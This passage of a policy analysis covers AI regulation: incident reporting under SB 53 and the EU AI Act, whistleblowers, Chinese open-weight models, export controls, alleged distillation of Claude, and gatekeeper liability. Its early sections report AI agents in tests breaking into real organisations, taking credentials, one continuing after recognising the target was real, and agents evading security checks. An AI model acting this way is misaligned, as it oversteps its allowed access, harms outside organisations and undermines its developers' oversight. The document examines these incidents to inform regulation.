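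OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

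Three organisations were affected:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took login credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the target was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model took and used.
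- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic found all three cases by 24 July and set out to notify the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from its developer's intentions. A month later it said they reflected both. The difference matters to lawmakers because better-sealed test environments would largely fix an operational failure, but a model willing to harm strangers to finish a task could do so in other settings too.

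OpenAI had asked the internal agent behind the Medicare breach to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

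OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relying on the Guardian, reports that the agency checked this inbox once a day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

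The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* page also links to an incident in which a Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service during a test, and to one in which OpenAI agents flooded a public software registry with malicious packages.

### What the companies had to report

SB 53 probably did not require a report of the Medicare breach or the Claude incidents, because nobody died or was injured and the losses were far below $1 billion. The Hugging Face case is less clear. Developers must report a model that deceives them, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but OpenAI's test was about hacking. The Next Web reports that outside assessors found that the agents evaded automated security checks. A regulator could argue that this counts as deceiving the developer, though OpenAI could reply that evading a check is different from deceiving the company.

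A shorter reporting deadline would have only partly helped Australia. The email came 83 days after the breach, and 54 of those days had passed by the date OpenAI is known to have documented the breach. Only the other 29 days were clearly a delay in reporting. If the laws had applied, SB 53's 15-day limit would have run out by 27 August and Illinois's 72-hour limit by 15 August. Anthropic contacted the organisations about three days after finding its incidents, but the earliest incident dated from April. For both companies, faster detection would have saved more time than faster reporting.

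The state laws also send reports to the authorities, which is the wrong place for this purpose. SB 53's reporting rules do not require a developer to tell the organisation that its model broke into. Services Australia could have repaired its portal sooner if it had known, whereas a California official could have done little except pass on the message.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two US representatives introduced on 23 July, would leave a different gap. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the bill. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report incidents only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find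 its weaknesses. This exception would exempt the Hugging Face breach and all three Claude incidents from reporting.

The exception makes some sense, because a good test is supposed to produce alarming behaviour, and a company that had to report all of it might test less. A better rule would exempt this behaviour only when its effects stay inside the test. A developer would then have to report a model that broke into a real company and harmed it, but not one that broke into a simulated company.

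Governments have meanwhile resorted to other powers. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents. Australia has set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Duties that begin only at release

A company can use a model for months before customers see it. Whether the law applies during that time depends on the duty.

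| Duty | When it begins |
|---|---|
| SB 53: safety plan, including weight security and internal use | When a large developer has started training a frontier model |
| SB 53: summaries for the state of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| SB 53: public report on a model | When the developer releases it to others |
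| Illinois: safety plan and yearly audit | January 2028, whether or not the model is public |
| EU AI Act: incident reports and security for systemic-risk models | When the model is placed on the market, though what counts is disputed |

SB 53 therefore applies before release, but mostly out of public view. The internal-use summaries are confidential and exempt from California's open-records law. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that Illinois requires such summaries too. Sharing a model with an outside firm mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment under either law. Anthropic could therefore give an unreleased model to Irregular without publishing anything about it, and would never have to publish a report if it never released the model.

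The laws don't cover the evaluation firm unless it also trains frontier models. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices such as checking before each test that the environment has no internet access. This is sensible, but it depends on Anthropic's contracts and goodwill, and a rival could ask for less.

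There is a reasonable case for waiting until release. Developers test models because they don't yet know what the models can do, and a public report on a half-trained model would soon be out of date. Release also used to be when a model could first affect people outside the company, but some agents can now reach the internet from inside it. A company's most capable model is also often one it hasn't released.

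In Europe, the dispute is about whether the Act covers such models at all. The Next Web says the duties to report serious incidents and secure a model begin when a company places the model on the market. OpenAI says an internal research model that it never placed on the market was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may still cover models that a company uses only internally. She considers the question especially important because companies now use AI heavily to develop more AI.

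The Act's text partly supports each side. It excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which seems to describe OpenAI's evaluation. But its preamble exempts internal use only if it is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a company's public chatbot might not be exempt. The Act could therefore cover an in-house model that supports a product but not one used only for experiments, even if the experimental model is more dangerous.

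### Who can raise the alarm

Outsiders cannot see most dangers inside AI companies, so the laws rely partly on employees to report them. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) explains that the law forbids retaliation against staff who report certain dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that officers and directors must receive a summary of the reports every quarter, unless a report accuses them. Covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. Davis Wright Tremaine says Illinois has gone further than California on internal reporting.

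A whistleblower's protection depends on their job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee with a Californian contract can safely report a violation of the act. Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can safely report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. Exactly who qualifies is unclear. A safety researcher probably does, but an engineer who works on the company's data centres may not, even if they notice an agent where it shouldn't be.

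That distinction could have mattered at OpenAI in May, when staff saw models reaching the internet. Letting the test continue may not have violated SB 53, so an engineer who warned the state would have been protected only if they were a covered employee and could show that the danger was catastrophic. The law would not have protected a contractor, because legislators removed contractors from the bill's protections before it passed. Someone at an outside testing firm would probably be unprotected too, even though the firm may be the first to see a model break out.

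## Do the laws reach foreign developers?

Audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections only work on companies that a state can compel to comply. Several of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which may be out of a law's reach for two reasons. Their models may fall below the law's threshold, so the developers have no duties under it. Or the models may meet the threshold, but the developers have no staff, offices or bank accounts that a regulator could reach. A legislature can fix the first problem by moving the threshold, but that wouldn't help California enforce its law against a company that operates only in Beijing.

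### DeepSeek and the threshold

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight reasoning model in January 2025. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) pointed out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53, which California passed that autumn, would not cover DeepSeek's latest models because they took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Yet the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the federal government, had found DeepSeek's models far easier to jailbreak and hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hijacking means planting instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker.

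SB 53 concerns catastrophes, so these findings about safeguards are relevant to it only if the models that anyone can trick are also capable of causing one. That was easier to rule out in 2025 than it is now. According to DW, China once trailed the United States by up to five years and now trails by a few months. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, names Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (the maker of GLM-5.3) as cheaper competitors to OpenAI and Anthropic, with models that customers can run themselves.

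Outsiders can't easily tell whether these newer models meet California's definition. Anyone can count the weights in a published model, but its training compute also depends on how much text the developer used. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their weights for each word fragment, which reduces the compute needed for training. A hypothetical model that uses 40 billion weights at a time and trains on 15 trillion fragments would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 4% of California's threshold. With ten times as much text, it would still be well below the threshold.

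The revenue test could exclude more companies. Alibaba, the e-commerce company that makes the Qwen models, earns more than $500 million a year, but a start-up such as Moonshot may not. The hypothetical model would also fall below the EU's lower threshold, though the European Commission could still designate it.

### When the developer ignores the law

Suppose Kimi K3 did meet every test in SB 53 and Moonshot published no safety plan. Moonshot could ignore a lawsuit from California's attorney general, and the state would then have to find company assets it could seize. Alibaba sells cloud computing around the world, so it has more to lose from a foreign judgment. The EU AI Act requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company willing to ignore the rest of the Act could ignore that duty too.

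China's government could compel all these companies, and it may yet do so. In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping called for open-source AI, which some listeners took as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster notes that Xi's next point was about ensuring "security and controllability", and that a Chinese regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal emphasis. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. American lawmakers therefore can't assume that Chinese developers will always be free to publish their best models, or count on Beijing to restrict releases to keep foreigners safe.

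### The July dispute over a ban

Four days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Parts of the administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models.

On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face, published a letter opposing "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the letter does not mention China directly and that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, signed over the following weekend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign.

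OpenAI seems to have been on both sides. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, drawing on the New York Times, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried that the two companies, which both planned to go public, would lock in their market position. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", saying they discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, disputes this and argues for a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, questioned whether the letter's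 new supporters were sincere.

The companies on both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and closed developers can lose customers to cheaper alternatives, so their positions are weak evidence about how dangerous Chinese models are.

Some critics with less at stake objected to how the companies had framed the choice. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that they should still be subject to rules on reducing risk. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes the same mandatory safety tests for Chinese models as for any others.

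### The August testing framework

The White House took the opposite approach in a framework for testing advanced models before release, which President Trump ordered in June and officials showed to AI companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it doesn't clearly define either condition. The government has 30 days to review a model before release. During that time the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release.

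The process is also voluntary for companies, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework's text, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as applying to American companies' open-weight models. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for the review anyway. A person familiar with the talks told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies that want the US government's goodwill, and "China doesn't care about that." Restrictions on Chinese models were being negotiated separately.

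Exempting open models from a review before release is odd, since their developers can't withdraw them afterwards. The best defence is that a 30-day delay could hurt American open models competing with Chinese ones that face no review. The exemption may not be settled, since Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

### Export controls before and after publication

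Export controls restrict what leaves a country. The United States can use them to make it harder for a Chinese company to build a model, but they don't cover an American downloading the finished model, because that is an import.

Export controls are most useful before training, when a developer needs thousands of advanced chips. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that companies headquartered in China need a US licence to buy such chips even for operations elsewhere (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). The department is also investigating whether firms such as Moonshot are getting advanced American chips (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). Officials have held preliminary talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.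 But chip controls may have encouraged open releases. DW describes China's many open-source models, built on "good enough" technology, as a response to the controls.

A government can also control the weights of closed models. President Biden's administration wrote such a rule in January 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded models whose weights were already public. President Trump's administration withdrew the rule shortly before it was due to take effect.

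In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a much broader step, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The models returned after the company worked with the government on security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the worldwide licence requirement unprecedented. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

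The law is also unclear about what counts as an export. Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, told Fortune (2026) that sending a model questions over the internet "is not exporting the model". The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to technology that foreigners use through the cloud.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Serving a large model to millions of people takes a lot of chips, so chip controls can limit use on that scale. They are much less useful against a gang that needs a single copy.

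### The alleged copying of Claude

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can partly make up for a shortage of chips. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of distilling Claude through 28.8 million exchanges on almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Reuters, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

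In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. The operators allegedly added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. Alibaba then used the transcripts to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The September figure averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter, so either the copying sped up after Anthropic complained or Anthropic had missed much of it at first.

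Anthropic made similar accusations against Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and others. It said Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, shown customers the answers as if they came from Kimi, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported later in June that it had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, either. The nearest thing to a reply came in July, when Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's coding tool because it considered the tool a security risk, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code*. A Reddit user had found that the tool was covertly sending data about users' systems to Anthropic. An Anthropic engineer called this an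 experiment to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code*.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the accusations against Moonshot by denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of distillation too.

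Anthropic's claims are detailed, but outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to Alibaba, and the company has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese rivals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* that separating illicit distillation from ordinary requests is like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

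If Anthropic is right, distillation makes the threshold problem worse. Its research found that copying a frontier model's general reasoning can help another model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over, so a distilled model could be dangerous and poorly protected yet stay below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. New York dropped a clause on distilled models from its RAISE Act, but even that clause would have been hard to enforce against Alibaba.

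American developers are easier to regulate, and their defences seem to make some difference. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities because of the model's safeguards, then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which it thought had weaker protection. A duty to prevent copying would therefore have to cover older models and every leading company, or copiers would switch to the models it left out.

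### Do domestic rules push users to foreign models?

Opponents of domestic regulation often argue that it drives people to Chinese models that no American law controls. Just Security argues that if the United States shut down its own open-weight development, most governments, universities and start-ups would build on Chinese models because they can't afford to build a frontier model themselves.

A shift to foreign models would cancel out a safety rule's benefits only if the rule made American models noticeably worse or more expensive and the foreign models were good substitutes. The people who switched would also have to do enough extra harm to outweigh the harm the rule prevented.

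Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse an American model and 100 succeed. A new safety rule cuts the success rate from 10% to 2%, but 200 of these people switch to a foreign model, where 30% succeed. Successful misuse falls to 76 cases, 16 on the American model and 60 on the foreign one. The rule increases successful misuse only if at least 286 people switch. Nobody knows the real numbers, and they would differ between fraud and biological weapons.

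There is good evidence that Chinese models are close substitutes for many purposes. *U.S. Anthropic ban opens door for open-source AI, particularly from China* reports that the four most-used models in one week in June came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing a product on a Moonshot model.

But this doesn't show that regulation made people switch. The June ranking covers the week in which the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic announced the order on a Friday, so most of that week's use came before it. Axios attributes American companies' growing use of Chinese models to low prices and nearly equal quality. The paperwork SB 53 requires seems unlikely to change either much. A rule that takes a model off the market, or a ban on publishing weights, could have a much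 larger effect.

Malicious users do try several models, as the network behind the smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi did. Companies' own safeguards already give these users a reason to switch models, so a law requiring similar safeguards might add little to that incentive. Lawfare also published a broader argument against the idea that the United States shouldn't regulate AI because China won't.

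### Hosting sites, cloud providers and importers

A government that can't compel Moonshot to comply can still regulate the companies that bring its models to local users. These could include sites that host the weights, cloud providers that run them for customers, and importers, meaning businesses such as Anysphere that build products on the models.

| Party | What a law could require | Who could avoid it |
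|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | Remove or label models that fail a safety test | People who use foreign sites or already have a copy |
| Cloud provider | Add safeguards, watch for misuse and close accounts | People who run the model on their own machines |
| Importer | Test the model before selling a product based on it | People who use the model directly |
| Government buyer | Refuse products based on models that fail | Private customers |

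Open weights make testing easier. A government can test a published model without its developer's permission, and every unmodified copy has the same weights, so thousands of small importers would not each have to repeat the basic tests. The tests would come too late to stop the first downloads, but cloud providers and importers could act on the results.

Such rules might also reduce American companies' dependence on foreign suppliers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares free Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms strategy. A company gives the weights away, sells products around them and benefits from customers' dependence.

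These rules would work best on ordinary businesses, which want legal certainty and have assets to lose. They would be much less effective against attackers like those the NCSC saw in late 2026, who were already using cheap open models. A criminal who has the weights and enough chips of their own doesn't need a hosting site or a cloud account.

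## Should a law aim at whoever causes harm or whoever can prevent it?

Courts and legislatures were placing duties on third parties long before AI. Requiring a hosting site to test Chinese models before offering them is another such duty, though it may seem unfair because the site didn't train the models or defraud anyone. Two legal scholars, Guido Calabresi and Reinier Kraakman, worked out when such duties make sense.

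### The cheapest cost avoider

Calabresi, who published *The Costs of Accidents* in 1970, thought it axiomatic that accident law exists mainly to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them (Posner, 2005, *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*). The law should therefore put responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm for the least money, whether or not that party is the most to blame.

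*Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, describes an Italian case that follows this reasoning. A schoolgirl fell against the glass wall of a gym during a lesson and was badly hurt. In 2003 a court in Venice held the education authorities liable, partly because they were in the best position to control the risk. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, as it did after the accident, while the girl could have protected herself only by giving up gym. The court also found negligence, so its decision didn't depend only on who was best placed to prevent the accident.

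In 1972 Calabresi and Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. That takes both knowledge and control, and in AI one party often has the knowledge and another the control. An employer knows what its hiring software is for but can't retrain the model, while the developer can retrain it but may know nothing about the jobs.

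Calabresi also counted the cost of administering the law. It is cheaper to find and supervise five developers than 1,000 businesses, so a developer can be the better target even if a business could prevent the harm a little more cheaply.

Posner, a judge and a founder of the same field, admired the book but thought Calabresi had condemned the existing law of negligence without studying how it worked. Later research suggested that negligence law does reduce accidents. Posner also warned that shifting costs can make other people less careful. Calabresi credited workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of fault, with greatly reducing accidents at work. But it may have increased injuries because workers took less care. Similarly, accounts staff who trust Zoom's deepfake detector might stop phoning back to check unusual payments.

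### Kraakman's four conditions

Calabresi wrote about accidents, whereas a scammer intends harm. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered parties who could stop misconduct by withholding their cooperation, though they neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it. For example, an accountant can refuse to approve false accounts. Gatekeeper liability penalises such parties if they cooperate.

*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing gatekeeper liability. Applying them leads to different results for a closed-model developer, an open-weight developer and a platform that hosts models.

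**Penalties on the offender must fail to deter serious misconduct.** Whether they fail depends on the offender, so the answer is the same for all three gatekeepers. Foreign spies and scam gangs in Cambodia meet this condition. An employer who uses hiring software carelessly usually doesn't, because the state can identify and fine them directly.

**A law should target a gatekeeper only if the gatekeeper lacks enough reason to act on its own.** Closed developers already ban many abusive users, partly to protect their reputations, but they don't bear the victims' losses. An open-weight developer has less reason to act, since it may never learn who misused its model. A hosting platform may even gain visitors from harmful models, as Civitai may have from its celebrity variants. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) examines what platforms do without liability and cautions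 that stricter rules can have unintended effects on prices, business models and investment.

**The gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even if the offender looks for alternatives.** The developer of a closed model can refuse requests to write a romance scammer's messages, but the scammer can use many other models. Far fewer models can take over a hardened network, so refusing that request is more likely to prevent the harm. An open-weight developer controls access only until it publishes the weights. A hosting platform can stop new downloads from its own site but can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

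Targeting a gatekeeper may not prevent harm if the gatekeeper has already given up control. The US Supreme Court ruled against the file-sharing company Grokster in 2005 for encouraging people to infringe copyright, and the company closed. But Zittrain points out that its software kept working on users' computers, so people could go on trading music with it.

**The gatekeeper must be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.** A closed developer can read what users ask for, but the messages from the fake dating apps looked like ordinary role-play. An open-weight developer can test for dangerous abilities before release but can't monitor private use afterwards. A hosting platform can search for the tag "Celebrity", but this will miss uploads if people learn to leave the tag out.

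Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away plainly bad customers, from chaperones, who know their clients well enough to supervise them. A closed developer might chaperone a large business customer, but a site with 900,000 models can hardly be more than a bouncer.

Judged by these conditions, closed developers are good gatekeepers for abilities that few models have, but much weaker ones for everyday fraud. There is a case for giving open-weight developers duties before release, but almost none for requiring them to police users afterwards. Hosting platforms fall in between, since making harmful models harder to find may deter a schoolboy but not an organised gang.

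### What gatekeeping costs everyone else

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people. Laidlaw (2010) objects in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* that the traditional theory treats people subject to a gatekeeper's control mainly as possible wrongdoers and neglects their rights to privacy and free expression. If an AI company reads millions of conversations to find a few criminals, nearly all the people it reads about are innocent, and the company doesn't owe them the duties that a public authority would.

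A badly designed duty can even discourage gatekeepers from looking for misconduct. In 1991 a court found the online service CompuServe not liable for defamatory content because it considered the company a passive distributor. Four years later, a New York court treated another service, Prodigy, as the publisher of a defamatory message because Prodigy screened what users posted. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by screening less, until Congress overrode the Prodigy decision in 1996. A law that punished AI companies only for failing to report threats they had noticed would similarly discourage them from looking for threats.

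Still, if the law exempts gatekeepers, victims can end up with nobody to sue. In *A Gatekeeper Approach to Product Liability for Amazon*, Austin Martin (2021) describes a motorcyclist who died in 2014 after a helmet he bought from a third-party seller on Amazon came off in a crash. A court ordered the manufacturer to pay $1.9 million, which it had not paid by August 2018, and Amazon settled for $5,000. Martin would make a marketplace liable if it could control the seller's access and profited directly from the sale. Civitai would meet the first condition because it can remove any variant it hosts, but it might not meet the second when downloads are free.

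### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should apply to large AI companies based on characteristics of the company, rather than of a particular model or use. Ball now works for OpenAI, which such a law would cover, but he wrote the paper before he joined.

The two are concerned with risks such as AI systems deceiving their developers, committing crimes on their own, or helping people make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. They leave out narrow systems that process insurance claims or recognise faces, and note that identity fraud is already illegal. Their argument has four main premises.

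1. *Models are a poor trigger.* Besides being an increasingly weak guide to ability, training compute is hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing that one model uses to generate training data for another. Triggering the law by dangerous abilities instead would give companies a reason not to look for them.
2. *Uses are a poor trigger too.* If training has made a model deceptive, its users probably can't detect or fix that. Rules on use also cover far more people. Under a Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm, because the algorithm helped to decide who saw the advertisement.
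3. *Some dangers belong to the company as a whole.* A spy might steal a training method, or an insider might sabotage safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if a capable agent lacked knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model had it.
4. *Companies change more slowly than models.* American law regulates many banks as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. It regulates drugs one by one because a pill usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

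They conclude that the law should cover any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on frontier research. They expect frontier rules to apply to five to ten companies in the United States. A covered company would report regularly on new abilities and risks across all its work, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one.

The third premise looks stronger after the summer of 2026, when unreleased agents broke into other organisations during tests and research. The first premise is persuasive about definitions. Spending measures danger no better than compute does, but here it is only used to identify the companies that need watching, which is easier. A spending test would also cover start-ups that spend heavily but earn too little to face SB 53's main duties.

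SB 53 is already partly this kind of law, since some of its duties, such as protecting model weights, apply to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a similar hybrid, with a trigger based partly on models, a sensible intermediate step.

They admit that companies might split their spending among subsidiaries, although courts and regulators have ways of treating related companies as one. They are more worried that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, a problem to which they write "we do not have any very good answer". Strict rules on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help, so they recommend investing heavily in defending critical infrastructure. Their proposal is best suited to the period when only a few companies have a dangerous ability.

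### Regulating the use

The venture capital firm a16z argues for punishing harmful uses and leaving model development alone. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't dictate how to make hammers. The firm says rules on how developers build models would burden small companies without changing whether a criminal is liable for fraud. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), similarly argued that a model's creator can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, any more than the maker of a web browser or calculator can. He wanted strict rules for high-risk uses such as health care and criminal justice.

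The hammer comparison works fairly well for open-weight models, whose makers lose control of them, but badly for closed ones. A hammer maker can't see that a customer is about to misuse a hammer, or take it back, whereas Anthropic can sometimes see a customer planning an attack and close the account. The comparison also assumes that someone misuses the tool, so it barely applies to a model that breaks into a company by itself during a test.

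An article in Fortune (2026) makes a better argument for rules on use. Regulators who test a model before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. The article instead proposes continuous evaluation in the real world, based on how we regulate driving and medicine. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want continuing supervision, so the two sides disagree less about when to check for danger than about who should do it.

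Hoffmann's study for CSET supports a mix of measures, because no single remedy suits all six routes to harm she found. For example, a chatbot filter won't correct a welfare agency's miscalculations, and a right of appeal won't stop someone from building a nudify app. This is a good reason to have different laws for different harms, but it doesn't show that every harm needs a duty at every stage of the supply chain.

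### One set of scams and three possible targets

Suppose scams that rely on AI-written messages cost a country's residents $100 million a year. All the scammers use one developer's model, through 500 small apps, and contact their victims on one messaging platform. Lawmakers could require the model developer, the app makers or the messaging platform to look for fraud and block it.

The developer would spend $10 million a year and block half the losses. The app makers know their customers better and would block 60%, but they would spend $100,000 each, which adds up to $50 million. The platform would spend $25 million and block 40%.

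These figures assume that a blocked scammer gives up. Suppose instead that scammers blocked from a model or app switch to another and still take 80% of the money the block would have saved, while those blocked from the platform take only 25% by going elsewhere, because their victims are on the platform.

| Duty on | Cost of duty | Losses left, no switching | Total, no switching | Losses left, with switching | Total, with switching |
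|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100m | $100m | $100m | $100m |
| One developer | $10m | $50m | $60m | $90m | $100m |
| 500 app makers | $50m | $40m | $90m | $88m | $138m |
| One platform | $25m | $60m | $85m | $70m | $95m |

The totals are the sums Calabresi wanted to minimise. If scammers can't switch, the developer is the best target, even though the app makers would block more fraud. If scammers can switch, the platform is the best target, a duty on the developer saves only slightly more than it costs, and a duty on the app makers is worse than having no law. If the platform's figures stay the same, the developer remains a better target than the platform as long as scammers recover less than 70% of the losses the developer blocks.

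Covering a second gatekeeper may not be worth the cost, even if covering it alone would have been, because there is less harm left for it to prevent. Without switching, covering the platform as well as the developer would cost another $25 million but prevent only $20 million of harm, which is 40% of the remaining $50 million.

The result also depends on how bad the harm is. Suppose three companies have the only models that can take over a bank's network, and the expected loss from such attacks is $1 billion a year. Duties that cost the three companies $30 million in total and block half the attacks would prevent $500 million in losses. If an open-weight model then caught up and let attackers cause 80% of those losses after all, the duties would still prevent $100 million. Regulating a gatekeeper that most offenders can get around may therefore be worth the money when the harm is very large,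 even if it would be a waste for small scams.

### When the mismatch is a flaw

It makes sense for a law to cover someone other than the offender if that party can prevent enough harm to justify the burden of the duty, and if penalizing the offender would prevent less. Duties on frontier developers to prevent rare catastrophes meet both conditions while few models can cause one. Duties on Google and Apple to stop leading people to nudify apps might also meet them, although neither company makes the pictures.

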